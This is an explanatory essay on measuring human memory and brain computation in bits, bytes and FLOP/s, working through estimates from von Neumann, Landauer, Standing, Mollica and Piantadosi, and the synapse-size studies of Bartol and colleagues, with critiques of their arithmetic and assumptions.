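# Measuring Human Cognition as Storage and Operations per Second

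## What does it mean to measure a mind in bytes and operations per second?

Attempts to describe the human mind in the units of computing usually ask either how many gigabytes a person remembers or how fast a brain runs. People have published answers since at least 1958, when the mathematician John von Neumann put the brain at roughly 10¹¹ bits per second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, lists many later figures, which reach 10⁴³ operations per second for a simulation that follows individual molecules. The figures differ this much because they measure different things, not because of measurement error.

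A mind's size in bytes can mean how much the brain's tissue could store, how much a person can show they remember, the size of a file describing every connection in the brain, or the memory a computer would need to do what the person does. Speed is ambiguous in the same way. Each second, a brain goes through an enormous number of electrical and chemical events and the person makes a handful of choices, while a computer doing the same job might need more operations than either count or far fewer.

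Most of the interest in such numbers came from people trying to predict when machines would match human minds. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil compared the growth of computer speed with an estimate for the brain to predict the year hardware would catch up. Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted a brain estimate as one input to a forecast of when training various kinds of AI system would become feasible.

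### The units

A bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely options. The psychologist George Miller, in *The Magical Number Seven* (1956), used the example of a man's height. If a man is as likely to be over six feet tall as under, finding out which takes one bit, whether his height is measured in inches or centimetres. Choosing among four equally likely options takes two bits, and choosing among eight takes three. In general, choosing among N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits.

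The same unit applies to hardware. Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1957), a reprint of the 1948 paper that founded information theory, credits the word "bit" to J. W. Tukey and points out that a switch with two stable positions can store one bit, so N switches can store N bits. A wheel with ten positions stores one decimal digit, or log₂ 10 (about 3.32) bits. Using one unit for both what someone finds out and what a device could hold makes it possible to compare minds with computers. It also causes much of the difficulty, because a switch that could hold a bit may not hold any information that anyone wants.

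A byte is eight bits, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible values, more than enough for one letter of plain English text. A book of 300 pages with 2,000 characters on each takes about 600,000 bytes. Each larger unit is a thousand times the one before: a kilobyte is 10³ bytes, a megabyte 10⁶, a gigabyte 10⁹, a terabyte 10¹² and a petabyte 10¹⁵. The raised number, or exponent, is the number of zeros, so 10⁶ is a one followed by six zeros. Increasing the exponent by one multiplies the quantity by ten (an "order of magnitude"). Exponents can make big gaps look small. For example, 10¹⁷ is ten thousand times 10¹³, which is the ratio of about two and three-quarter hours to one second.

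The older unit for measuring speed is the instruction, a single basic command to a processor, such as adding two numbers, fetching a value from memory, or skipping ahead if a result is zero. MIPS stands for millions of instructions per second. A 10-MIPS machine runs a program of 50 million instructions in five seconds.

The newer unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two floating-point numbers. Computers store these numbers as significant digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. Multiplying 3.5 × 10² by 2.0 × 10³ to get 7.0 × 10⁵ is one FLOP. Multiplying a thousand pairs and adding up the results takes 1,000 multiplications and 999 additions, or 1,999 FLOPs. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs a machine performs per second, so a machine that runs at 10⁹ FLOP/s finishes that calculation in about two millionths of a second. Carlsmith lists a graphics processor that cost around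 $10,000 in 2020 at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

MIPS and FLOP/s have no fixed conversion rate, because many instructions do no arithmetic, and on many modern chips a single instruction can do several floating-point operations at once.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. Its branching dendrites collect signals from other neurons, and a long fibre, the axon, carries the neuron's own signal away. When the voltage across the cell's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and a brief electrical pulse travels down the axon. That pulse is a spike. At the ends of the axon it arrives at synapses, the junctions with other cells, where it can trigger the release of a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and pushes the receiving neuron's voltage up or down. (It can, but often it doesn't: release is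 a matter of probability.)

The expected size of that push is the synapse's strength, which modelers call its "weight". Strength changes with the recent and older activity of the two neurons, and these changes are among the ways a brain learns. So estimates of the brain's storage tend to start from synapses, and estimates of its speed from spikes arriving at them.

For half a century, neuroscientists believed the brain contained about 100 billion neurons, according to *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016). When Suzana Herculano-Houzel looked for the study behind the number, she found that everybody had assumed somebody else had done the counting, as she recalls in BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?*. So she dissolved brains into a kind of soup and counted the neurons' nuclei in it. In 2009 her group published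 an average of 86 billion, which is now the standard figure.

The usual estimate that the human brain has 86 billion neurons comes from four male brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates from their standard deviation of 8.1 billion that the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain study he could find, by Roberto Lent's group, used the same technique on five elderly women and gives an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely concludes that nobody knows the number. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the usual figure against Goriely, even though the five brains from Lent's own group averaged 67 billion. The disagreement matters little here because the entire disputed range, 61 to 99 billion, spans a factor of 1.6, while estimates of the brain's memory and speed disagree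 by factors of thousands or more.

The synapse count is much less certain. Anatomists need an electron microscope to see synapses, which begin to decay shortly after death. Most of the estimates Carlsmith found put the average at 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, for a total of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, cites one study of cortical tissue that found nearly 30,000 per neuron. He also halves the product of neurons and synapses per neuron, because each synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. The higher count and the halving partly offset each other, so 86 billion neurons with 30,000 synapses each gives a total of 1.3 × 10¹⁵, just above the usual range.

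These counts are easy, maybe too easy, to turn into a speed for the brain. In a 1996 estimate that Carlsmith quotes, Robert Freitas multiplies 10¹⁰ neurons by 10³ synapses by ten firings a second and reads the product as 10¹⁴ bits per second. He then divides by 64, because large supercomputers worked in 64-bit words, and arrives at roughly 10¹² FLOP/s. The arithmetic is correct, but the conversion assumes that a spike at a synapse is worth exactly one bit and that 64 of these events are worth one floating-point operation. Multiplying the counts gives no reason to believe either assumption. Other estimates in the same survey are in "synapse operations" or "complex operations", so even totals that agree may not measure the same thing.

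### One phone number, three measurements

Take a woman who learned a seven-digit phone number years ago and now recites it in about three seconds.

There are 10⁷ possible seven-digit numbers, so recalling one shows that she has retained log₂ 10⁷, or about 23 bits, which is just under three bytes. This is functional memory, the information a person can be shown to have kept, and it depends on the test and on what she knew beforehand. If every number in her town starts with the same three digits, she only had to learn the other four, which carry about 13 bits. If the tester offers her four numbers and she picks the right one, she has shown at most two bits, and she had a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly. Her speed at this level is 23 bits in three seconds, or about 8 bits per second, which probably reflects how fast people speak as much as how fast they remember.

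In the brain's tissue, 24 synapses could hold the number if each could settle reliably into just two strengths, like Shannon's switch. But nobody can point to 24 synapses in her head that do hold it, and the memory may well involve a great many more, some of which also serve other memories. Storage capacity is the most that a physical system could hold, so it doesn't measure how much of that capacity a brain uses or how efficiently. A count of every spike in her head during those three seconds is similarly imprecise, because it includes the activity that keeps her upright and lets her hear the traffic outside.

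Nowinski estimates how much space a description of the brain's wiring would take. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, which he rounds up to five bytes. Recording which two neurons a synapse joins, and at which of their terminals, takes 14 bytes. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, the whole list comes to about 6 petabytes, or nearly 20 if it includes each synapse's location and size. A neuroscientist who wants to map a brain needs this figure, but it doesn't measure how much the brain's owner remembers, though people sometimes confuse the two.

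A computer can store the phone number in three bytes, or seven as plain text, and find it in an alphabetical list of a thousand contacts with about ten comparisons. Any computer ever sold can do this faster than she can. But the program matches her only at turning a name into a number. She can also hear the question across a noisy kitchen, realise that "your sister" means Anna, decide whether the person asking ought to have the number, and say it aloud. Doing all of this takes a system far more computation than ten comparisons. Carlsmith therefore defines task performance as a specified relation between inputs and outputs, so that a figure in FLOP/s always applies to a stated set of tasks.

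Simulating a brain takes memory as well as speed. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a simulation on the scale of a human brain, did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the synaptic weights. According to Carlsmith, he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step, using extra operations to make up for the missing storage. A single number for "the computing power of the brain" leaves out such tradeoffs, and Carlsmith's estimates assume that the machine has enough memory and can move data fast enough.

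The three measurements constrain each other only weakly. The woman can't remember more than her brain tissue could hold, unless she stores some of it elsewhere, such as in an address book. The machine's requirement can be larger or smaller than the other two, depending on the task. Looking up a number requires very little, while simulating every molecule in her brain is beyond any computer.

### "Enough to match" and "equivalent to"

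Even at the level of the machine, saying that some number of FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does sounds like saying that the brain is equivalent to that number, but these are different claims.

Carlsmith uses an analogy to distinguish these questions. Someone wants to build a brick bridge across a river and wonders whether they have enough bricks. The only existing bridge is an old one. They can count its bricks if it is brick, or work out how many bricks would do the same job if it is steel. Either way, they may end up confident that 100,000 bricks is enough without learning the minimum, since a more efficient design might need only a tenth of that. And if they ask how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to, it's unclear what the question means.

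Brain estimates have both problems. A computer that could run a faithful model of the brain's signalling could do the brain's tasks, if the model is right, but a quite different method might need less computing power. Carlsmith notes that it seems easier to show that a given amount is enough than to show that nothing smaller would be. Paul Christiano, one of the advisers he consulted, expected that on at least a few tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources. The brain's own computing power would then be evidence about the minimum for those tasks, but Carlsmith did not investigate this.

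The brain's equivalent in FLOP/s depends on what "equivalent" means. It might mean the FLOP/s needed to perform the brain's tasks by any method, by a method that resembles the brain's, or with a system that engineers could realistically discover through training. These numbers could easily differ, and "resembles" is vague enough to allow several values for the second. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*, a paper about the physical limits on measuring brain activity, says that the brain performs a "rough equivalent" of at least 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on 15 watts of power. It qualifies this figure with "according to one definition" and warns against taking the analogy with digital computers literally, but people who repeat such figures tend to leave out the qualifications.

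Carlsmith thinks a computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could probably match the brain's performance on tasks, and he puts the chance that matching it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at less than 10%. Both estimates assume that the right software exists, though he says it may be very hard to create.

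## How much information does a person remember?

A person who can recite a seven-digit phone number has remembered about 23 bits. Most of what people remember is harder to count because they can't recite it. Someone who read a novel last year may be unable to retell a single chapter but still notice that a quoted sentence isn't from the book. Psychologists have to infer the amount of that kind of knowledge from test scores.

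### From test scores to bits

Suppose some people spend two minutes reading a passage and then answer 100 true-or-false questions about it, averaging 80 right. Other people answer the same questions without reading the passage and average 60.

Both averages include lucky guesses. Someone guessing at true-or-false questions gets half of them wrong, so the readers, who got 20 wrong, guessed 40 times and knew the other 60 answers. The people who hadn't read the passage got 40 wrong, so they guessed 80 times and knew 20 answers. Reading the passage therefore added 40 answers, each worth at most one bit. That is at most 40 bits in 120 seconds, or a third of a bit per second.

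*Learning 10,000 Pictures* (Standing, 1973) reports an experiment in which five students looked at 10,000 photographs for five seconds each, 2,000 a day for five days. In each of 160 trials, they then saw one of those photographs beside a new one and wrote down which looked more familiar. They averaged 27.2 errors, so they were right 83% of the time.

If they made 27.2 wrong guesses, they probably made about 27.2 lucky ones too, which leaves 105.6 trials out of 160, or 66%, in which they knew the answer. Standing's formula is M = S(T − 2E)/T, where M is the number of pictures remembered, S the number shown, T the number of trials and E the number of errors. For 10,000 pictures, it gives M = 6,600.

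At one bit per picture, the students remembered 6,600 bits from 50,000 seconds of viewing, or 0.13 bits per second. This count is probably too low, because the students didn't know which pictures Standing would test or what he would pair them with. They had to remember enough about each picture to tell it from whatever new one turned up. How many bits that takes depends on how the brain stores pictures, which the test didn't measure.

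### Landauer's billion bits

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research estimated how much information people retain. He reviewed his own and other people's experiments, in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music, then took a test minutes or days later. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains that Landauer often compared people who had seen or heard the material with people who hadn't, then divided the amount remembered by the study time. He got very nearly two bits per second for every kind of material.

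He also estimated how many bits people store per item. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) reports that he converted picture-recognition scores into bits by treating each stored image as a random code, which gave 10 to 14 bits per item. He used a dictionary study to estimate how many words Stanford students knew, and calculated that a code for the sounds would take 30 to 50 bits per word. Each of his methods gave a total of around 10⁹ bits.

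A simple version of the random-code calculation for Standing's students gives each picture one of C possible codes at random. A picture the student has seen always matches its own code in memory, but a new picture may also match one of the 10,000 codes in memory by chance. When it does, both pictures look familiar and the student has to guess. Half of those guesses are right, so an error rate of 17% means that chance matches happened in 34% of trials. The probability of a chance match is about 1 − e^(−10,000/C), and setting this equal to 0.34 gives C ≈ 24,000. Each code therefore takes log₂ 24,000 ≈ 14.6 bits. Ten thousand codes take 146,000 bits, and dividing by 50,000 seconds gives 2.9 bits per second, not far from Landauer's rate.

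That is 22 times the strict count of 6,600 bits, though both come from the same 160 answers. Random codes also use more storage than this score requires. A machine could have 24,000 switches, one for each possible code, and turn on the matching switch whenever it saw a picture. It would make errors at the same rate using only 24,000 bits, which is 2.4 bits per picture or about half a bit per second.

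Standing's smaller tests also suggest that people don't store pictures this way. If every picture had a 14.6-bit code, students who saw only 100 pictures should have made about one error in 500 trials, but they made one error in 20 trials.

The random-code method also makes different materials look more alike than they are, because it uses logarithms, which shrink differences. Two days after seeing 1,000 items, Standing's students remembered 615 if the items were words, 770 if they were ordinary photographs, and 880 if they were striking photographs, such as a dog with a pipe in its mouth. The method converts these scores to 11.0, 11.9 and 12.9 bits per item, or 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6 bits per second. If Landauer's picture and word rates came from a similar calculation, their agreement is less remarkable.

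Dividing by study time is also questionable. In another experiment, Standing gave students two seconds per picture and found that they remembered 90 out of 100, the same as students who had five seconds, so their rate per second was two and a half times as high. In *High-Fidelity Visual Long-Term Memory within an Unattended Blink of an Eye* (2017), Kuhbandner, Rosas-Corona and Spachtholz showed people pictures for half a second each, with words printed over them, and told them to attend to the words. In a surprise test, people still recognised the pictures well above chance. The figure of two bits per second may therefore reflect the pace that experimenters chose as much as a limit on how fast people can memorise.

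The lifetime total is the rate multiplied by the time spent awake. Sixteen hours a day for 70 years is about 1.5 × 10⁹ seconds, which at two bits per second gives 2.9 × 10⁹ bits, or about 370 megabytes. Merkle gives the result as "somewhat over" 10⁹ bits, or a few hundred megabytes, and thinks it is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. The total would be about 90 megabytes at the half a bit per second found with the row of switches, and 24 megabytes using the strict count.

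This multiplication leaves out forgetting after the test. In experiments published in 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much time he saved when he relearned them 20 minutes to a month later. The savings fell rapidly at first and then levelled off, as Rubin and Wenzel (1996) describe in *100 Years of Forgetting*. If only a tenth of what people remember after a few days lasts for life, the lifetime total falls to about 3 × 10⁸ bits.

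Failing a test doesn't prove that a memory has gone. In *Two case studies of very long-term retention*, Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues (2021) had co-author Richard Atkinson relearn adjectives from lists he had memorised for his dissertation experiments 67 years earlier. He didn't realise that the words came from his dissertation, but he averaged 2.9 correct words per run through the list when they were in their original order and 1.6 when they were scrambled. A recognition test would probably have credited him with nothing. Maxcey and colleagues call this evidence, which comes from one man on two days, anecdotal. In *Analyzing the Empirical Course of Forgetting*, Wixted (1990) warns more generally that nobody usually knows how a test score relates to the underlying memory, so a score that falls by half may not mean that half the memory has gone.

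Lawrence Hunter's *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988) criticized Landauer's estimates in *Cognitive Science*, the journal that had published them. Landauer (1988) titled his reply *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. On that reading, 10⁹ bits is functional memory, which gives a lower bound on the brain's capacity but no upper bound. The same year, Merkle used the estimate to suggest that people could build a device with human skills using "little more hardware than we now have". That follows only if the device would need little more storage than the remembered information takes up, which Landauer's tests can't show.

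### How much detail do people keep?

According to *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images*, another problem with Standing's result is that his old and new pictures were so different that people could have told them apart by remembering a short verbal description of each.

Standing's own data give a rough estimate of how much information a short description carries. In one experiment, students looked at 200 pictures and then wrote descriptions of all the ones they could remember, usually in about six words (such as "Train crossing a trestle"). They recalled about 52. Standing then tested how often a description would fit a picture by luck, using 200 pictures the students hadn't seen. Each description had a 13% chance of fitting one of them well, or about a one in 1,400 chance for any single picture. A six-word description therefore carries about log₂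 1,400, or 10.5 bits. This estimate is within Landauer's range and doesn't depend on random codes.

*Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (Brady, Konkle and colleagues, 2008) reports a harder test. People looked at pictures of 2,500 objects over five and a half hours, then saw pairs of pictures and chose the one they had seen before. The new picture in each pair showed a different kind of object, another example of the same kind, or the same object in a different state, such as open rather than closed. People chose correctly 92%, 88% and 87% of the time, respectively, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Remembering only a description like "a cabinet" would help with just the first kind of pair, so people must have remembered more detail.

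For 2,500 pictures and 92% accuracy, the random-code calculation gives 13.8 bits per picture, the same exponent that Mollica and Piantadosi report for this experiment. They write that memory "could encode 2^13.8 unique items", or about 14,000, but this is the number of distinguishable codes, not a limit on how many pictures someone could learn. Standing found no such limit in tests of up to 10,000 pictures, and people remembered more pictures when they were shown more.

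The harder pairs are worth at most one more bit per answer, since each answer depends on one difference between two pictures. Nobody knows how many other details people could have answered questions about, so Brady and colleagues said that they had raised only the lower bound. The review *Keeping it real* reports that some other kinds of memory test have suggested a more modest capacity, but with no significant drop in the detail of what people do remember.

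### What it takes to know English

Mollica and Piantadosi instead estimated the difference, in bits, between a learner's initial uncertainty about English and an adult speaker's. Their method doesn't need study times or a theory of how memory stores information. They assumed a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms.

| What an English speaker knows | Lower bound (bits) | Best guess (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
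|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Sound sequences of words | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Word meanings | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| How common each word is | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

The best guess is about 1.5 megabytes. Over 18 years, that averages 1,900 bits a day, which would take about 16 minutes to memorize at Landauer's rate.

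Mollica and Piantadosi got their small figure for syntax by counting the ways to group the words in a sentence into pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. A three-word sentence has two groupings, so knowing the right one takes one bit. An 11-word sentence has 16,796, which takes 14 bits. They added up these bits for 111 textbook sentences that linguists had chosen to cover the main constructions of English, and assumed that the sentences shared almost no structure. Their method leaves out syntactic rules that don't affect grouping, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject. Still, the total would have to be hundreds of times too low for syntax to take up as much space as the sounds of words.

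To estimate how much people remember about word frequency, Mollica and Piantadosi asked 251 people which of two words was more common, and 76.6% of the answers were right. They reasoned that people sort words into M frequency categories and answer wrongly when both words fall into the same one, so 1/M = 0.234 and M is about four, which takes two bits per word. But people who have to guess between two words are right half the time. With the usual correction for guessing, M is about two, and each word takes one bit. Mollica and Piantadosi also found four categories by measuring how far apart in frequency two words had to be before people could tell them apart, so two bits may still be right. The difference is only 40,000 bits in a total of 12.5 million.

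Nearly all of the total comes from word meanings, so the estimate depends on how the information in them is measured. The model places meanings in a space where similar ones lie close together, like a map with hundreds of dimensions instead of two. A child who has never heard the word "accordion" knows only that its meaning is somewhere in a large region of size R. Learning the word narrows this to a small region of size r, though she may still be unsure whether a concertina counts. With N dimensions, the model's formula for what she has learned is (N/2) log₂(R/r) bits. The values of r and R come from the distances between each word and its near and distant neighbours in WordNet, a database of relations between English words. For 10,000 nouns, this gave between 0.5 and 2 bits per dimension. The best guess uses one bit per dimension and 300 dimensions, so each word takes 300 bits and 40,000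 words take 12 million.

The formula seems to contain a mistake. The entropy of a normal distribution depends on the logarithm of its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation. If R and r are standard deviations, as the paper says, the square cancels the ½ and the best guess doubles to 24 million bits.

A bigger uncertainty is whether 300 dimensions means 300 separate things to learn. The number comes from a 1997 study of word meaning by Landauer and Susan Dumais, and Mollica and Piantadosi cite other work with estimates from 100 to 500. If two dimensions are correlated, as size and weight are, someone who knows a word's position on one already knows something about the other. Words also overlap in meaning, so a child who knows "dog" has little left to learn about "puppy".

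Mollica and Piantadosi do allow for this kind of overlap when they count the sounds of words. A word takes 43 bits for a learner who knows only how common each speech sound is, but 16 bits for one who also knows which sounds tend to follow the previous three. They settled on ten bits per word. A similar discount for meanings would cut that estimate from 12 million bits to about three million.

The estimate may also be too low. Mollica and Piantadosi point out that people may understand a word more precisely than the distance to its nearest neighbour implies. Their total also leaves out knowledge of which words tend to occur together, how to understand hints, and what particular people's accents sound like.

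For their lower bound, they suppose that children are born with all 40,000 concepts, a view they associate with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, and only have to work out which word goes with which concept. This calculation doesn't need a space of meanings. There are 40,000! ways to match words to concepts (40,000 × 39,999 × 39,998 and so on down to 1), and log₂ of this number is about 553,809, or 14 bits per word. So a word's meaning could take anything from 14 bits to the 1,000 in their upper bound. Even at twice the upper bound, English would take only about ten megabytes.

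### What these counts leave out

Merkle points out that Landauer did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle. Such skills can last a very long time. Denis Cousineau, another of the co-authors whom Maxcey and colleagues tested, spent 74 hour-long sessions in 1998 and 1999 learning to pick out unfamiliar shapes from displays. When he tried again 22 years later, he began at about the speed he had reached by his 12th session, and within a few sessions he was close to his old best. He had obviously kept some of what he learned, but there is no list of possible answers from which to calculate how many bits he kept.

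People also answer questions by working things out. Someone who can multiply any two two-digit numbers can give 8,100 answers of up to about 13 bits each, which would take about 100,000 bits to memorise as a table. But she remembers only a much smaller table and a procedure. A tester who counted her correct answers would overestimate how much she has stored, though counting only the small table would leave out most of what she can do with it.

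People partly work out their memories of events in the same way. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" or "smashed into" each other. A week later, they asked whether the students had seen any broken glass, though the film had shown none. Of the 50 students who had heard "smashed into", 16 said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit". The students seem to have combined what they saw with what they heard afterwards and what they knew about car crashes. If the film had included broken glass, the same answers would have counted as correct memories. Maxcey and colleagues add that retrieving a memory invariably changes it, so testing someone twice may not measure the same memory twice.

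Prior knowledge also affects how much people can take in. Nickerson (1965) contrasts people's good memory for pictures of people, places and things with their poor memory for meaningless black-and-white patterns in an earlier experiment by Craig Mooney. After seeing just 15 other patterns, people recognised one they had seen before at close to chance. The patterns may have been at least as complex as photographs, but people had nothing to connect them with.

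According to the LessWrong post *One Minute Every Moment*, people asked to remember a string of 0s and 1s probably store each digit much as they would a 5 or a 7, because they have no special code for binary digits. So seven binary digits might take up as much room in memory as a seven-digit phone number, even though they carry 7 bits and the phone number carries 23.

Expertise can greatly increase how much a person remembers from a brief look. In a 1973 experiment by William Chase and Herbert Simon, a chess master studied a position from a real game for five seconds, then correctly placed about 16 pieces from memory. A beginner placed about four. When the pieces were arranged randomly, the master's advantage almost disappeared.

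Specifying one of 64 squares takes six bits, and specifying one of the 12 kinds of piece takes up to 3.6 more. At 9.6 bits per piece, the master remembered about 150 bits and the beginner about 40. The master's rate was 30 bits per second, 15 times Landauer's. But a master has seen the same groups of pieces thousands of times, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and can remember each group as a single item. The master may therefore have stored no more new information than the beginner, if we count only the choice of groups. Counting what the master knows about the groups would mean including knowledge built up over years of chess, which the master also uses to remember every other position.

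## How much information could the brain's synapses hold?

Landauer's 10⁹ bits came from testing people. Most other figures for human memory come from counting parts of the brain, and they are far larger. Landauer (1986) mentions two that were popular when he wrote. One was von Neumann's 10²⁰ bits. The other was an old estimate of the number of cortical synapses, which people had started quoting in bits, as if each synapse held exactly one.

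Von Neumann supposed that the brain has 10¹⁰ neurons and that each can take in about 14 distinct impressions per second, at one bit per impression. He also supposed that people never truly forget anything, so the brain needs room for every impression it ever receives. A 60-year life lasts about 2 × 10⁹ seconds, so the total comes to 14 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10⁹ = 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits.

Without that last assumption, the figure has little to do with memory. A telephone line can carry speech for decades without storing any of it. Someone who stares at a white wall for an hour receives a vast number of impulses, but she could write down everything she will remember about it in a sentence. The sum also counts the same information repeatedly. If one neuron's spike makes a second neuron fire, which makes a third fire, that adds three bits for one event. Storing the total in 10¹⁵ synapses would take 280,000 bits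 in each. Von Neumann wrote that people were as ignorant of memory's location as the Greeks who placed the mind in the diaphragm.

### From synapse size to bits

Most later estimates multiply the number of synapses by the number of bits each can hold, which is log₂ of the number of strengths it can reliably take. For a long time people guessed the number of strengths. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, assumed one byte per synapse, or 256 strengths, and got 100 terabytes for 100 trillion synapses.

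Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, replaced the guess with a measurement. Many of the synapses that excite a neuron sit on spines, tiny knobs on its dendrites, and a synapse's strength closely tracks the size of its spine's head. Sizes vary continuously, so counting the distinct ones requires knowing how precisely the brain sets them. Occasionally an axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both receive the same spikes, so if activity determines strength, they should be equally strong. Any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets synaptic strength.

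Bartol and colleagues looked for such pairs in electron-microscope reconstructions of the rat hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories. The main block measured 6 by 6 by 5 thousandths of a millimetre and contained 449 synapses, including ten usable pairs. Tissue from two other rats provided seven more. The two heads in a pair were nearly the same size, with a typical standard deviation of 8.3% of their mean, compared with 39% for synapses that one axon made on different dendrites.

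With a spread of 8.3%, two sizes have to differ by about 17% before an observer can tell them apart reasonably well. The largest spine head had 60 times the volume of the smallest, and covering that range in steps of 17% takes log 60 / log 1.17, or about 26 steps. A synapse can therefore have about 26 distinguishable strengths and hold log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits.

At this rate, 10¹⁴ synapses would hold 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 59 terabytes, and 10¹⁵ synapses would hold 590 terabytes. Moravec had assumed ten times as many possible strengths per synapse as Bartol and colleagues found, but his total was less than double theirs because storage depends on the logarithm of the number of strengths.

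"Reasonably well" means getting the size right 69% of the time. If the observer picks a neighbouring size the other 31% of the time, the errors reduce the information per synapse by about 1.2 bits, from 4.7 to 3.5. Bartol and colleagues still call 4.7 bits a lower bound, partly because mistakes in tracing the spines could make pairs look less alike than they are.

Three of the same researchers later took part in a reanalysis of the main block. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) sorted 288 spine heads by volume. Starting from the smallest, they put each head in the current bin if its volume was close enough to that of the bin's first member, and otherwise opened a new bin. This produced 24 bins, give or take about five. If synapses used every size equally often, each would hold log₂ 24, or 4.59 bits. But the fullest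 bin had 36 spines, compared with 12 per bin in an even split, and accounting for such unevenness lowers the estimate to 4.1 bits.

The newer method is less sensitive to extreme values. Adding one very large spine from an older dataset raises its count from 24 to 25, but raises the 2015 method's count from 26 to 39. Samavat and colleagues also put the typical spread within a pair at 12%, not 8.3%. Much of that difference may come from their formula for the standard deviation, since the usual small-sample correction multiplies the result by √2 when there are only two measurements. With a spread of 12%, the 2015 method would have given about 19 strengths, or 4.2 bits.

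All of this tissue came from CA1, one part of the rat hippocampus. In another part, the dentate gyrus, Bromer, Bartol and colleagues (2018), in *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses*, found only 6.5 distinct sizes, or 2.7 bits. Half an hour after stimulating the synapses to strengthen them, they found 12.9 sizes, or 3.7 bits. With the binning method, *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* gives five sizes, or two bits, for the unstimulated dentate gyrus. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, collected measurements from several mammals, including humans, and got an average of two to three bits from spine volume or area. At two bits each, 10¹⁴ synapses could hold 25 terabytes. That is less than half of 59 terabytes, but the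 uncertainty in the synapse count affects the total more.

People who cite these numbers sometimes mix up the units. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) cites Bartol and colleagues for "roughly 4.7 distinguishable states per synapse", but they reported 4.7 bits. A synapse with 4.7 states would hold log₂ 4.7, or 2.2 bits, which is less than half as much. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) puts the brain's capacity at no more than 10¹⁵ bits and calculates that this much storage would cost $50,000, at $0.05 per "Gb". Hard drives cost about $0.05 per gigabyte, not per gigabit, so 10¹⁵ bits, or 125,000 gigabytes, would cost about $6,250.

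### Why a brain can't use all of it

Someone with a microscope could in principle read 4.7 bits from a synapse, but a brain has to read its synapses through spikes, which is much harder. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* distinguishes the information an ideal observer with direct access could recover, which is log₂ of the number of states, from the information a network can retrieve, which is limited to what affects its neurons' firing.

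Synapses are also noisy, because a spike often releases no chemical. If a spike releases chemical with probability p, averaging out the randomness to within 8.3% takes (1 − p)/(p × 0.083²) spikes. For p = 0.1, that is about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike per second. Bartol and colleagues calculated this to find how long a synapse must average its activity to set its size that precisely. The same randomness affects retrieval, so no single spike can convey the 4.7 bits.

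Interference between memories probably reduces capacity more. In John Hopfield's 1982 model of memory, a network might have 1,000 artificial neurons, each either on or off, with a weight between every two. Storing a pattern adds 1 to the weight between two neurons if the pattern puts them in the same state, and subtracts 1 if it puts them in opposite states. Given part of the pattern, the network can then fill in the rest, because each neuron switches to the state that the weighted sum of the others favours. But every pattern uses the same weights, so each one adds noise to the recall of all the others. In the 1980s, Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated that recall of random patterns breaks down beyond about 0.14 patterns for each connection onto a neuron, or about 138 patterns in this network.

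Those 138 patterns contain 138,000 bits. The network has 499,500 weights, so it stores about 0.28 bits per weight. But each weight is the sum of 138 ones and minus ones, and the spread of its possible values comes to 4.6 bits when measured the way Samavat and colleagues measured spines. That is about the same capacity per connection as in the rat hippocampus, but the network can use only 6% of it.

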